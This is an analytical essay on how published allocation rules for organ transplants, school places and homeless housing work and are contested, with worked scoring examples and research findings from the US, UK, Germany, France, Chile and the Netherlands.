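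The kidney allocation rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The fifth of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the fifth of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still matters a great deal for the other kidneys, but it now counts from the start of dialysis if the patient started dialysis before joining the waiting list. This change helped patients whose doctors had been slow to refer them, a group in which Black patients were over-represented.

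Robinson credits the process with letting patients challenge moral choices that might otherwise have looked technical, and with publishing forecasts before the change and audits after it. The process was also slow and expensive, and most participants were transplant professionals. Public objections changed the rule, but nobody compared the process with a closed committee that produced the same rule, so the episode cannot show whether the meetings made patients more willing to accept a low rank.

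### How the lung score ranks two patients

The lung composite allocation score came into use on 9 March 2023, according to *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score*. It combines medical need, expected benefit and distance into a single total, calculated separately for each patient and each donor. The weights changed in May 2026. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the old and new maximum points, which are rounded here.

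| Attribute | Who scores highly | Old maximum | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Patients likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Post-transplant survival | Patients likely to live five years after one | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type | Patients with few compatible donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies | Patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' organs | 5 | 4.7 |
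| Height | Patients whom few donors' lungs would fit | 5 | 4.7 |
| Age | Patients under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past donation | Patients who once gave an organ themselves | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | Patients whose hospital is near the donor's | 10 | 15 |

It is a points score, because people chose the weights, but its two survival attributes are themselves predictions from statistical models.

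Suppose lungs become available from a donor with blood type O. Hale, an adult with blood type AB, is in a hospital near the donor. Iqbal, also an adult, is much sicker, has blood type O and is in a distant hospital. Neither earns points for antibodies, height, age or past donation. The invented percentages below show how much of the maximum points for each factor each patient earns.

| Attribute | Hale's share | Iqbal's share | Hale, old points | Iqbal, old points | Hale, current points | Iqbal, current points |
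|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 8% | 36% | 2 | 9 | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| Post-transplant survival | 72% | 56% | 18 | 14 | 17.0 | 13.2 |
| Blood type | 0% | 100% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 100% | 30% | 10 | 3 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | | | **30** | **31** | **33.9** | **30.9** |

Iqbal ranked first by one point under the old weights, and Hale now ranks first by three, although neither patient's health has changed. (The 2026 change also replaced the scales that convert distance into a share, but the example holds those scales fixed.) Anyone with the table can see that distance made the difference and argue about whether it should have.

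### Skipping patients on the list

A published score decides who gets an organ only if the people making the offers follow it. In 2024, procurement organisations skipped patients on the list for 19% of deceased-donor transplants, six times as often as a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The official term is allocation out of sequence, which HRSA's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines as giving or offering an organ in a way that departs from the match run and from policy. Staff record a code for each patient they pass over. The codes cover operational problems, donor emergencies and attempts to place an organ quickly, and there is also a code for "other".

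In February 2025, The New York Times described a common method of bypassing the match run. A procurement organisation makes an "open offer", which lets a chosen hospital give the organ to any of its patients. A doctor at that hospital then chooses the recipient, and that doctor has a duty to the hospital's own patients and no reason to consider patients elsewhere.

Time is part of the explanation. At a November 2025 meeting of the national transplant network's lung committee, one member said that hospitals have an hour to reply to the first notification and then 30 minutes for each patient in turn, even when several are at the same hospital (OPTN, 2025). Getting through the first 20 patients could therefore take 11 hours. Meanwhile, the donor's condition may worsen, and a team that had accepted may back out late. The committee's vice chair said that staff facing a long list may prefer to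 place the organ quickly. Government representatives pointed to wider geographic sharing, which puts more distant hospitals near the top of each list. Becker's Hospital Review also cites the Times's finding that favouritism and ease were partly to blame.

These overrides are very different from those in Pokharel and colleagues' model, where the caseworker departs from the rule only after comparing what both households would gain. A coordinator who makes an open offer may know nothing about the patients further up the list except that contacting their hospitals would take time.

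Patients are also poorly placed to detect skipping. In Grigoryan and Möller's model, two people who share what they know can always detect a violation of the queue, but patients at home do not see the match run and may never learn that they were skipped. A government representative told the lung committee that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. That figure may overstate the harm, because it includes patients far down the list who might never have received the organ anyway. One committee member asked whether being skipped makes a patient more likely to die or leave the list, and said the committee did not know.

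### Does skipping save organs?

Defenders of out-of-sequence allocation argue that it is better to give an organ to a lower-ranked patient than to discard it. One lung committee member thought some organs would always have to be allocated out of sequence for this reason. The argument is strongest for a kidney that many hospitals have already refused, since each further refusal takes time and makes the next surgeon less likely to accept.

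HRSA replies that the share of organs going unused rose while skipping rose. This weakens the claim that skipping saves organs but doesn't refute it. If procurement organisations were recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, both figures would rise even if every skip saved an organ. The evidence from 2025 is somewhat stronger. Skipping fell that year, and Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that hospitals and procurement organisations discarded fewer donor kidneys than in 2024. If skipping had been saving large numbers of kidneys, discards should have risen. But there were also fewer deceased donors in 2025, and hospitals may have become more willing to accept difficult kidneys. A proper test would compare organs that coordinators offered out of sequence with similar organs that they didn't, at the same hour after the first offer.

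Federal rules let a transplant hospital redirect an organ that would otherwise be wasted. According to government advice that HRSA quotes, the rules give this power to hospitals and do not authorise procurement organisations to skip patients. A procurement coordinator who skips patients could therefore be breaking the rules, even if the organ would otherwise have been wasted.

HRSA began pressing the network over skipping in August 2024. HRSA's *September 2025 Update* (2025) lists the steps that followed, including a remediation plan, a working group, and an instruction to the committee that monitors members' conduct to review the data. HRSA also planned to make staff record a justification whenever they used the "other" code, which an auditor could then question. In late August 2025 the health department opened a public dashboard that shows possible skipping by organisation and period. HRSA's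 *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* describes it as a way for patients, researchers and regulators to spot patterns.

The share of allocations out of sequence was 15.2% by June 2025, down from 19% of transplants in 2024, though the two figures may not count quite the same thing. The dashboard opened after June, so it cannot have caused this part of the fall. Lung committee members saw a further decline that autumn. One thought procurement organisations had changed their habits because people were watching, and the vice chair said some organisations had hired staff and managed their lists better. In May 2026 a transplant physician, commenting anonymously on the lung policy, wrote that skipping had returned to its level before the 2023 score. No experiment separates the effects of the press, the regulator and the extra staff. But the lung ranking had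 not changed when the decline began, so the ranking cannot have been the whole problem.

### An emergency change to the lung points

The government had meanwhile concluded that the lung ranking was part of the problem. In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analysis linked a rise in skipping to the 2023 score, which had sent lungs to more distant hospitals. The proposed remedy was to give more points for proximity, so that fewer distant hospitals would appear near the top.

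The lung committee met on 17 November to consider three ways of doing this. Simulations suggested that the version with a 15% weight would shorten the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduce the number of hospitals among the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and transplants for children and very short patients might fall slightly. All twelve members who voted wanted to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring. When asked for a second choice in case the board insisted on a change, nine picked the 15% version and three abstained.

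Three days later the board raised the weight to 15% under an emergency procedure that allows a change before public comment. The simulations do not support the patients' warnings that many more people would die. But the expected benefit was also modest, and a representative of the network's statistical contractor had warned that the change might increase skipping, as hospitals tried to make up for reduced access for patients who are short or have blood type O. HRSA says the change "will not completely alleviate" the problem.

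In a letter of February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups asked when the public would be able to comment, when the change would start, and why the board had overridden its own experts. The foundation later reported that the network had acknowledged the letter but not answered it. The new points took effect in May, and the comment period ran until 3 July. Neeraj Sinha commented that a change that could wait six months was hardly an emergency. The surgical and medical directors of a Florida lung programme added that hospitals unwilling to travel could already filter out distant offers. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also objected, and nearly 350 people had commented through the foundation's website by the time of its final appeal. The site offered a template that took one minute to send, so the number shows that the campaign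 was well organised but not how most lung patients felt.

The new weights remain in effect. All of them are published to four decimal places, and the protest was about how the board had changed them. In Daniels and Sabin's terms, the board had disclosed the rule without giving reasons that the people affected thought adequate, and had invited objections only after deciding. The board also moved away from what the public says it wants. Of the 10,008 people questioned for HRSA's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025), 80% wanted their own organs to go to the patients with the most urgent medical need rather than to the local area. HRSA did not ask them how they would feel if strict attention to urgency led coordinators to ignore the list.

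### Exceptions to the score

Every organ score misses something about some patients, so most allocation systems have an official way to request higher priority. The American liver score relies on blood tests that show how badly the liver is failing. A patient with liver cancer can have fairly good results while a tumour grows towards a size too large for a transplant to help. The patient's doctors can request an exception, which substitutes a higher score. Until 2019, regional boards of doctors decided these requests, and similar patients could do better in one region than another. A national board with written guidance then took over.

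This arrangement is close to what Davis meant by structured discretion. The doctor has to make a case, colleagues from elsewhere judge it, and published guidance limits how far their judgments can differ. The arrangement still favours patients whose doctors write persuasive requests. And if many patients get exceptions, an ordinary score gives a patient less priority, so other doctors have more reason to request exceptions too.

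Since 2018, the ranking for heart allocation has placed patients in six levels of urgency, partly according to the treatment they are receiving. Doctors can ask for an exception or choose a treatment that puts the patient on a higher level. After the change, hospitals made much more use of a temporary balloon pump that qualified patients for the second level. Some patients surely needed the pump, but the records can't be used to tell them apart from patients who were given it to raise their priority.

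### A British formula that put younger patients last

Since 2018 the United Kingdom has offered many donated livers to patients in order of their transplant benefit score. A model estimates how long each patient would live over the next five years with the liver and without it, and the patient with the largest difference ranks first.

The five-year limit disadvantages younger patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 4.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, a gain of 0.8 years. A 62-year-old who would live for 2.0 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one gains 2.3 years, and so ranks higher. This is defensible if the older patient's danger is the only concern. But the younger patient might live another 30 years with a new liver, and the formula counts only the first five. Narayanan and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm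 systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024) that this limit, combined with the way the model used age, left younger patients with little chance of a high score however ill they were.

Patients with liver cancer had a different problem. Attia and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2023 that a cancer diagnosis could implausibly improve a patient's predicted survival without a transplant, and so lower the patient's priority. No official had singled out either group. The faults came from choosing a short horizon and from gaps in the records of past patients.

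Outside doctors could find these faults because the formula was public and they could test it on invented patients. A similar bias spread across dozens of surgeons' private judgements would have been much harder to demonstrate. Yet the criticism took about five years to reach a wide audience, and a patient who saw only her own score would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### False entries in Germany

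In Germany the ranking worked as designed, but some doctors entered false information. In 2012 investigators found that staff at Göttingen's university hospital had manipulated liver patients' records, and similar manipulation was later found at several other hospitals. Some patients were falsely recorded as being on dialysis, which raised their scores and moved them ahead of sicker people elsewhere. Grigoryan and Möller's audits would have missed this, because every organ was allocated correctly according to the recorded information.

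Parliament made such falsification a crime in 2013. A court acquitted the main Göttingen defendant in 2015, partly because no criminal law clearly prohibited the conduct at the time. The doctors had misstated the facts to help their own patients, as a housing officer might by recording Evans's injured back as a disability. Their patients were also in real need, and the doctors did not know the patients in other hospitals who lost livers as a result.

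The number of deceased donors in Germany fell by 27%, from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. Commentators widely attributed this to the public's reaction to the scandal, which fits the timing, but the number had already fallen from 1,296 in 2010, before the news broke in 2012. *Decline in Organ Donation in Germany* (Schulte et al., 2018) examined hospital records from 2010 to 2015 and found that the number of potential donors had risen by about 14%, while hospitals were reporting a smaller share of them to the organisation that arranges donation. Much of the fall therefore happened before anyone could ask a family for consent. The scandal may have discouraged hospital staff from making those reports, but that would be a loss of trust among professionals rather than the public, and the donor count can't show whether lost trust or overwork was the cause.

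### Donation as a measure of trust

Donation still looks like a better test of acceptance than a survey, because people who stop trusting the system can leave it. The United States had two organ scandals in 2025, one about allocation and one about donor safety. The Times published its investigation of skipped patients in February. There was a congressional inquiry in the summer, along with reports that staff had prepared patients who still showed signs of life for organ removal.

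Removals from organ donor registries rose immediately after the safety reports. After an article on 20 July, a national registry recorded an average of 412 removals a day, compared with 52 a day a week earlier. Texas lost more than 4,200 people from its registry in a single week, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists*. *When Headlines Hurt*, by Biziorek, Shami and colleagues, compared Google searches about leaving a registry before and after nine news events in 2025. Four of the five jumps in searches came on the day of a negative story or soon after. The themes of the negative coverage included inequity and donor safety, so the study does not isolate the effect of either.

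Deceased donation then fell for the first time in 14 years, according to AOPO (2026), the trade association of the procurement organisations. The number of deceased kidney donors fell by about 4%, from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025. AOPO blamed the summer's press coverage, but its members were the subject of that coverage and had an interest in blaming it. Heart, liver and lung transplants kept rising (San Bernardino American News, *Trust Issues in Kidney Transplants*, 2026), and the total number of transplants rose by about 2% (Rapid City Post, *Public mistrust linked to drop in deceased donor organ donations*).

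The removals can explain almost none of the drop of 663 kidney donors. Biziorek and colleagues mention a reported 20,000 removals in July 2025, out of roughly 170 million registered donors. Fewer than one American in a hundred dies in a given year, and only about one death in 180 leads to donation, so 20,000 typical people would produce about one donor a year. Families may have refused more often, which would be a loss of public trust, or procurement staff under investigation may have become more cautious about which cases to pursue, which could be a safety improvement.

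A before-and-after comparison cannot settle which it was, because no similar country had the same year without the scandals and several things changed together. Kidney recoveries began to fall in June, before the July article, and in September the government moved to decertify a procurement organisation in Miami. Later figures will be even harder to interpret. Stein (2026), in *Are you an organ donor?*, reported in October that transplant teams may now raise donation with families before the families have decided whether to continue life support. By November there were also disputed new guidelines for a procedure that restores blood flow to organs before removal, which Stein (2026) covered in *A new policy could help solve the U.S. organ shortage*.

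The order of events suggests that safety matters more to donors than allocation. Skipping grew for years, and the February investigation made it widely known, but kidney recoveries began to fall only in June. It makes sense that donors would react more strongly to a report that staff may act before a patient is dead, which describes a danger to them, than to skipped lists, which harm people they will never meet. HRSA's survey, which ended in February 2025, also found that 30% of people did not know enough to say whether the donation system was on the right track. Some of them may not have known that a ranking existed.

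Patients on the waiting list know much more about the ranking than potential donors do, but they have no equivalent way to show distrust. A lung patient who thinks the score is unfair can write to the board or try another hospital, but leaving the list means giving up the chance of a transplant. Registry withdrawals therefore reflect the views of potential donors, and a steady number of withdrawals would not show that patients accept how the system treats them.

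## School places assigned by matching algorithm

Unlike patients on an organ list, who are all waiting for the same kind of organ, families want different schools, and each school can have its own order of priority. Many districts publish the priorities and use a computer to match pupils with places. The match also depends on how parents rank the schools, so parents need to know how their ranking affects their child's chances, and they may not know this even when the procedure is published.

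### How deferred acceptance works

Suppose Jonah, Kira and Leo are applying to three schools, Hill, Lake and Park, with one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonah's list | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Kira's list | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Leo's list | Lake | Hill | Park |
| Priority at Hill | Jonah | Leo | Kira |
| Priority at Lake | Kira | Jonah | Leo |
| Priority at Park | Leo | Kira | Jonah |

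Under deferred acceptance, each pupil first applies to the school at the top of their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to the next school on their lists, and that school compares them with the pupils it is already holding. Places become final only when there are no more rejections.

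| Round | Applications | Hill holds | Lake holds | Park holds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jonah and Kira to Hill, Leo to Lake | Jonah | Leo | | Kira |
| 2 | Kira to Lake | Jonah | Kira | | Leo |
| 3 | Leo to Hill | Jonah | Kira | | Leo |
| 4 | Leo to Park | Jonah | Kira | Leo | |

Kira loses Hill to Jonah but then takes Lake from Leo. Trying for Hill first did her no harm, because Leo's place at Lake was still provisional and her priority there did not depend on where she had listed it. If she had listed Lake first, she would still have got Lake, but she would have missed out on Hill if Jonah had moved away. Economists and mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that, whatever other families do, a pupil cannot use a false list to get a school she prefers to the one her honest list would get her.

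Boston's old procedure, immediate acceptance, made the places assigned in each round final. In the example, Jonah would get Hill and Leo would get Lake in the first round. Kira would then find Lake full, even though she had the highest priority there, and end up at Park. She could have had Lake by pretending it was her first choice. Honest parents could therefore do worse than parents who guessed correctly which schools would fill up.

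The guarantee that pupils do best by ranking schools honestly assumes that they can list as many as they like. New York allows 12, so families still have to choose which schools to include, but they do best to rank those 12 in their true order of preference.

### What New York and Boston replaced

New York's old high school admissions had no central matching procedure, according to *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025). Pupils applied to five of more than 600 programmes, and some received several offers while others received none. They could accept one offer and one place on a waiting list. This process was repeated, but there were too few rounds to pass on all the places that pupils turned down. Officials then placed most of the remaining pupils by hand at schools near their homes.

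Schools made choices that families could not see. A substantial number apparently hid places from the central administration to fill later. The system also encouraged principals to admit pupils through back channels, according to Chalkbeat's *Why New York City's high school admissions process only works most of the time* (2015), and about one in three future ninth-graders had no school until just before term.

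The city switched to deferred acceptance for pupils starting in 2004. In the first year, the number of pupils who got none of the schools they had chosen fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000. A change that large is good evidence that the central match used places better. Selective schools kept their discretion because they still ranked their own applicants, and the algorithm applied those rankings consistently, whether or not they were sensible.

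Boston already had a central procedure, and its administrators set the priorities, so individual schools had little room to manipulate admissions. Siblings of current pupils came first, children within walking distance had priority for half the places, and a random number broke ties. But parents had to plan their lists strategically. The district's guide advised them to "consider choosing less popular schools" for a better chance of getting their "first choice". Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues report in *The Boston Public School Match* that about 80% of applicants in the first registration period got the school they had listed first, but many of them may have wanted a different school.

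*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) examined a mistake that can be identified without knowing families' true preferences. If more pupils put a school first than it has places, nobody who puts it second can get in. A family that lists two such schools first and second therefore wastes its second choice. Of 15,135 pupils, 2,910 (19%) did this, and 782 of those ended up without a place. Only 63 of the 782 would have got a school on their list by leaving out the wasted choice, so the mistake did limited harm. It mattered more as evidence of unequal knowledge, because one parents' group was advising its members to pair a popular first choice with a safer second one.

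That inequality became a central argument for change. The district had to choose between deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. Both make it safe to rank schools honestly, but top trading cycles also lets pupils trade their priorities. Deferred acceptance can leave two pupils each wanting the other's place, because a swap would pass over a third pupil with higher priority at one of the schools. At a public meeting in 2004, the economists asked whether anyone would mind if two pupils who each preferred the school near the other's home traded priorities. People might mind if they thought walking to school was good for the neighbourhood, or if they expected a lawsuit from a family that had been passed over. A task force recommended top trading cycles, but Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues recount that the school committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance in July 2005.

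### Decoding the New York lottery

By 2021 New York had used deferred acceptance for 17 years, but parents still struggled to find out how it affected their children. When the pandemic disrupted tests and grades, the city began choosing pupils for all middle schools and some selective high schools by lottery. Each applicant had a single random number that applied at every school. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*, the computer scientist Amélie Marian describes how parents obtained these numbers and worked out what they meant.

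The education department at first refused to release the lottery numbers, saying that families would not understand such long strings of digits and letters. It released them after parents organised requests under the state's freedom of information law. They were 32-digit numbers in base 16, where the digits run from 0 to 9 and then from a to f. The department also declined to say how it sorted them, but Marian worked out from parents' results that lower numbers came first. A family could therefore closely estimate its place in the draw from the first two characters. A number starting with 0 was in the best sixteenth, and one starting with 80 was about halfway down.

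Parents also needed to know how good a lottery number each school required. The department refused a request for these cutoffs, saying it had not compiled them. Marian asked families to report anonymously how their number began, which school had accepted their child and which schools they had ranked higher. For each school, the worst reported number among children it accepted and the best among those it turned down gave a range for the cutoff.

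The results showed that some pupils had written essays that did not help them get a place. At Beacon High School, one of the city's most popular, pupils with a perfect assessment score of 400 also needed a lottery number in roughly the best two-fifths. Another school gave full marks to everyone who submitted an essay, so selection depended heavily on the lottery. Teachers at a third school spent hours marking essays from hundreds of pupils whose priority group had almost no places there.

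Parents also discovered that the department had broken its published policy of assigning new random numbers for waiting lists. In July 2022 it confirmed that it had reused the old numbers at some schools. Pupils with bad numbers were therefore disadvantaged again, while some who already had good places received several more offers. Parents could detect this simpler fault by comparing waiting-list numbers, whereas exposing a hidden swap under deferred acceptance can require every applicant's preference list, as Grigoryan and Möller proved.

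By May 2023 the department was showing all applicants their lottery numbers and giving clearer figures on places and offers, but it still withheld the cutoffs. Marian's survey filled only part of the gap, because it had 647 responses from high school applicants that year and covered about a quarter of the schools. Only 9% of respondents were from low-income families, compared with about 72% of applicants, so the parents who gained most from the work probably already had the most help.

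Marian considers the lack of transparency the main cause of parents' mistrust. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure trust, and disclosure would not have fixed everything parents disliked. Many thought it unfair to use one random number for every school, because a child with a bad number had no second chance. Research that Marian cites found that a single number slightly increases pupils' chances of getting their first choice and has little effect on their chances of getting no offer. Parents could still see the system as unfair if a department published the rule without explaining this.

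Parents may also not read what a department publishes. Fontaine and Dave, in *Spectrum of Trust in Data*, interviewed 30 New Yorkers who were choosing schools in 2017. They found the department's displays of school data were "virtually unused" and hard to read even for people who were good at finding information. Most parents started with Google. The interviews were about data on schools rather than admissions rules, but a 32-character lottery number is not much easier to interpret.

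### Fair procedure and unequal results in New Orleans

According to Brookings' *The opportunities and risks of K-12 student placement algorithms*, New Orleans and Denver in 2012 launched what are thought to be the first American systems to combine a single application for many schools with the deferred acceptance algorithm. The New Orleans system replaced a confusing mix of separate admissions processes, and its designers expected it to make enrolment simpler and fairer, but many families and activists came to see it as reproducing inequality.

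Akchurin and Chouhy (2024), in *Designing Better Access to Education*, found that the experts who designed and ran the system judged its fairness by its procedure, while education activists and families judged it by its consequences, against a history of racial inequality and broken promises of good schools for everyone. The study drew on thirty interviews with people involved in the district's education policy, along with government documents and local news. Thirty interviews cannot show how common each view was in the city, but they suggest why explaining the algorithm again might not have satisfied the critics, who could accept that it followed its rules and still object to who got the good schools.

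*Setting Priorities in School Choice Enrollment Systems* (Valant and Walker, 2023) tested the critics' suspicion with applications for the 2018–19 school year. It compared children who had put the same kindergarten first. Black applicants were 8.6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to get it, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points. Children poor enough to be eligible for free school lunches were 5.6 points less likely than other children to get their first choice.

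The algorithm used no information about race. The racial gap came from the priorities, especially the one for children living in a school's part of the city. Among applicants to the same first-choice kindergarten, Black children were 32 percentage points less likely than white children to have this priority and about 9 points less likely to have priority through a brother or sister. When Valant and Walker reran the match without the geographic priority, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Removing the sibling priority instead, or adding 10% more places, left the gap almost unchanged.

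In grades 1 to 8, the same matching method, deferred acceptance, favoured Black applicants by 5.3 points because the schools' priorities were different. For these grades, most schools gave top priority to pupils whose current school was closing, and those pupils were disproportionately Black.

Valant and Walker had no race or income records for a third of the kindergarten applicants and estimated them from siblings and neighbourhoods, but they found a similar racial gap among children whose records they had. Their simulations assume that families would have listed the same schools under different rules, which is less certain. Changing the priorities would leave most of the segregation in place, because Black and white families differed widely in the schools they asked for. Transport, information and preferences could all contribute to this.

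A short journey to school is a benefit, and some parents would defend a neighbourhood priority even after seeing these figures. But the results gave people good reason to question the rules, even though a check would have found that the program had followed them.

### What parents do with more information

Officials in Amsterdam have worried that openness would help parents manipulate the system. In 2016 the city adopted a lottery in which parents could safely list schools in their true order of preference, but many children got schools low on their lists, and parents complained and took legal action. In 2019 the city added a guarantee of a place, which meant that parents could potentially benefit from listing schools strategically. The school boards did not publicise this widely, and as word spread informally, they stopped publishing the lowest successful lottery number at each school.

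In *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice*, Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues asked 140 parents in the 2025 admissions round what they would do in a hypothetical round. Each parent imagined preferring schools A, B and C, in that order, and chose one of three lists. The honest list was A, B, C. A mild strategy replaced C with an oversubscribed school, X, and an aggressive one replaced both B and C with oversubscribed schools. These strategies can work when an algorithm is designed to give pupils schools near the top of their lists, because a pupil who has listed hard-to-get alternatives may be easier to place at A. They also raise the risk of getting no place.

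| What parents saw | Honest | Mild strategy | Aggressive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No odds | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| Realistic odds, with strategy risky | 57% | 38% | 4% |
| Altered odds, with a 90% chance of A from the aggressive list | 40% | 21% | 39% |

Tasnim and colleagues argue that explaining the risks could discourage harmful manipulation, but their results give this little support. Honesty fell by 23 percentage points when parents saw realistic odds, even though those odds made strategy look risky and not very rewarding. Aggressive lists became slightly less common, a difference of about two parents. Seeing the odds seems to have led parents who wanted to be strategic to choose the safer trick.

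Every parent also saw the three situations in the same order, so some may have become more strategic simply because they had thought about the problem for longer. The choices were hypothetical, and just over half the parents had a master's degree or a doctorate. The experiment doesn't show whether Amsterdam should publish the odds. Hiding them leaves the advantage with parents who hear about the loophole from friends. Earlier simulations suggested that strategic lists would improve the result for only 1–2% of pupils.

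A procedure that makes honesty safe should avoid this dilemma if parents believe that honesty is safe. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, tested this with 324 parents in and around Colchester, England. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places at seven invented schools, and each parent learned what each school was worth to them, from £55 for the best to £2 for the worst. Parents also saw their priority at each school and how many others had it as their favourite.

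A third of the parents faced deferred acceptance. Another third faced an "efficiency-adjusted" version, which starts from the deferred-acceptance result and sets aside priorities that keep other pupils from getting a better place without helping the pupils who hold them. The rest faced a rank-minimising procedure, which ignores priorities and gives pupils places as high on their lists as possible, on average.

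| | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who submitted an honest list | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Parents whose false list got them a worse place | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Parents whose false list got them a better place | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Average true rank of the school received (1 is best) | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Pupils who lost a school they preferred to someone with lower priority | 14% | 29% | 51% |

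Nearly three-quarters of parents under deferred acceptance misstated their preferences, although doing so could not help them. About 88% had passed a quiz on how the procedure worked, but a parent can know the steps and still not see that an honest list is best, especially after years of hearing that good school places go to people who plan carefully. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to submit an honest list.

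The measure of honesty is strict, since a parent who swapped two schools that were out of reach counts as dishonest. This helps explain why most false lists under deferred acceptance changed nothing. It may also partly explain why honesty was much lower than in Amsterdam, where parents picked from three ready-made lists instead of ranking seven schools.

The results change the case for deferred acceptance. Boston adopted it so that parents could safely rank schools in their true order of preference. Most parents in Colchester didn't do so, and the procedure's main advantage was that their mistakes harmed them less. Parents may therefore have good reason to accept a procedure they misunderstand. But the rank-minimising procedure gave them better schools on average, so anyone who cares little about priorities could reasonably prefer it despite the harm from parents' mistakes.

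### Committees in France and a lottery in Chile

France moved from an algorithm towards human judgement. Until 2017, a national platform called Admission Post-Bac matched school leavers with higher education courses. Most university degree courses could not legally select on merit, so when a course had too many applicants, the platform used fixed priorities and, as a last resort, a lottery. When a pupils' association demanded the source code in 2016, the ministry sent it about 20 printed pages, which few applicants could have used. In 2017, the data protection authority told the ministry to stop leaving these decisions to a program alone and to explain them better.

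The replacement, Parcoursup, opened in 2018. Applicants list courses without ranking them, and committees of teaching staff rank the applicants. The platform then sends offers over several weeks as applicants accept and decline. Many committees had thousands of files and used spreadsheet formulas for a first sort. The government published the platform's code but did not require universities to publish how their committees ranked applicants, so applicants could not inspect those formulas.

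The students' union UNEF went to court to obtain the committees' methods. A court in Guadeloupe ruled in its favour in February 2019, but in June the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, decided that only applicants could ask for the criteria, and only for those applied to their own case. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the law on the condition that, after each admissions round, every institution publish the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. Since 2023, course pages have also shown applicants in advance the approximate weight of each broad group of criteria, such as grades, though applicants usually still cannot recalculate their own position.

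Applicants for courses starting in 2026 still used Parcoursup. In surveys for the higher education ministry, most school leavers have said they were satisfied with their offers, but a large majority have also called the process stressful. These answers don't show whether they accept the committees' judgement, since someone can be happy with an offer and still think the method is unfair.

Many publicly subsidised schools in Chile used to select pupils through tests or interviews with families. A 2015 law banned most of these practices, and between 2016 and 2019 the government introduced, one group of regions at a time, a national system that assigns places with a deferred acceptance algorithm. Siblings of current pupils have priority, schools reserve 15% of places for disadvantaged children, and a lottery decides between applicants with equal priority.

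Opponents call the system the "tómbola", or raffle. In 2019 the government of President Sebastián Piñera proposed letting some schools consider academic merit again, but the bill failed in Congress. The system was still in use for the 2025 application round, and conservative politicians have kept campaigning for selection on merit. Opponents object mainly to the use of chance, which fits the dislike of lotteries in the survey experiments. Explaining the matching steps more clearly would not address that objection.

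Better information can still help Chilean families use the system. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues found in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (2022) that applicants tended to underestimate their risk of getting no place. When the platform warned families whose lists were risky, some added more schools, and their children were more likely to get a place. The warning helped because it was about the family's own list and came while they could still change it.

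## Housing for homeless people by vulnerability score

For much of the past decade, many American homelessness services ranked people for housing largely by their own answers to a short questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, whereas school matching relies mostly on facts that officials can check, such as a pupil's address. Anyone could download the questionnaire and see how each answer scored, but in Los Angeles the people answering it were not supposed to know they were being scored.

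### Before the score

According to OrgCode, a consultancy that helped write the VI-SPDAT, help before coordinated entry often went to whoever asked first, whoever was lucky, or people who had earned it by good behaviour. Caseworkers could also have complete discretion. Moses and Oliva (2022) point out in *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* that a person's chance of a home could then depend largely on which caseworker they got.

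Pokharel and colleagues used records from St. Louis to study how caseworkers placed homeless households from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used their own judgement to send each household to an emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. Because there was no scoring rule to compare the placements with, the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to estimate the usual pattern. They counted any placement that broke the pattern as an override.

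When places opened up, the overall share of overrides stayed about the same, but their direction changed. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the past week, the odds that staff would send a household to a shelter against the usual pattern were 19% lower. The odds of an override in the other direction were about 10% higher, though that difference could be due to chance. The odds of either kind of override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were also high in October, when the federal financial year begins, and 41% lower in December.

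Caseworkers who can make only a limited number of overrides might use them freely at the start of each week or year, as the theory described earlier allows. But Pokharel and colleagues warn that other calendar effects could produce the same pattern. Fewer staff work at weekends, and a household that has waited until Monday may be worse off than a typical weekday case. Because the decision tree is so simple, it will also count some placements as overrides only because it lacks the information that explains them.

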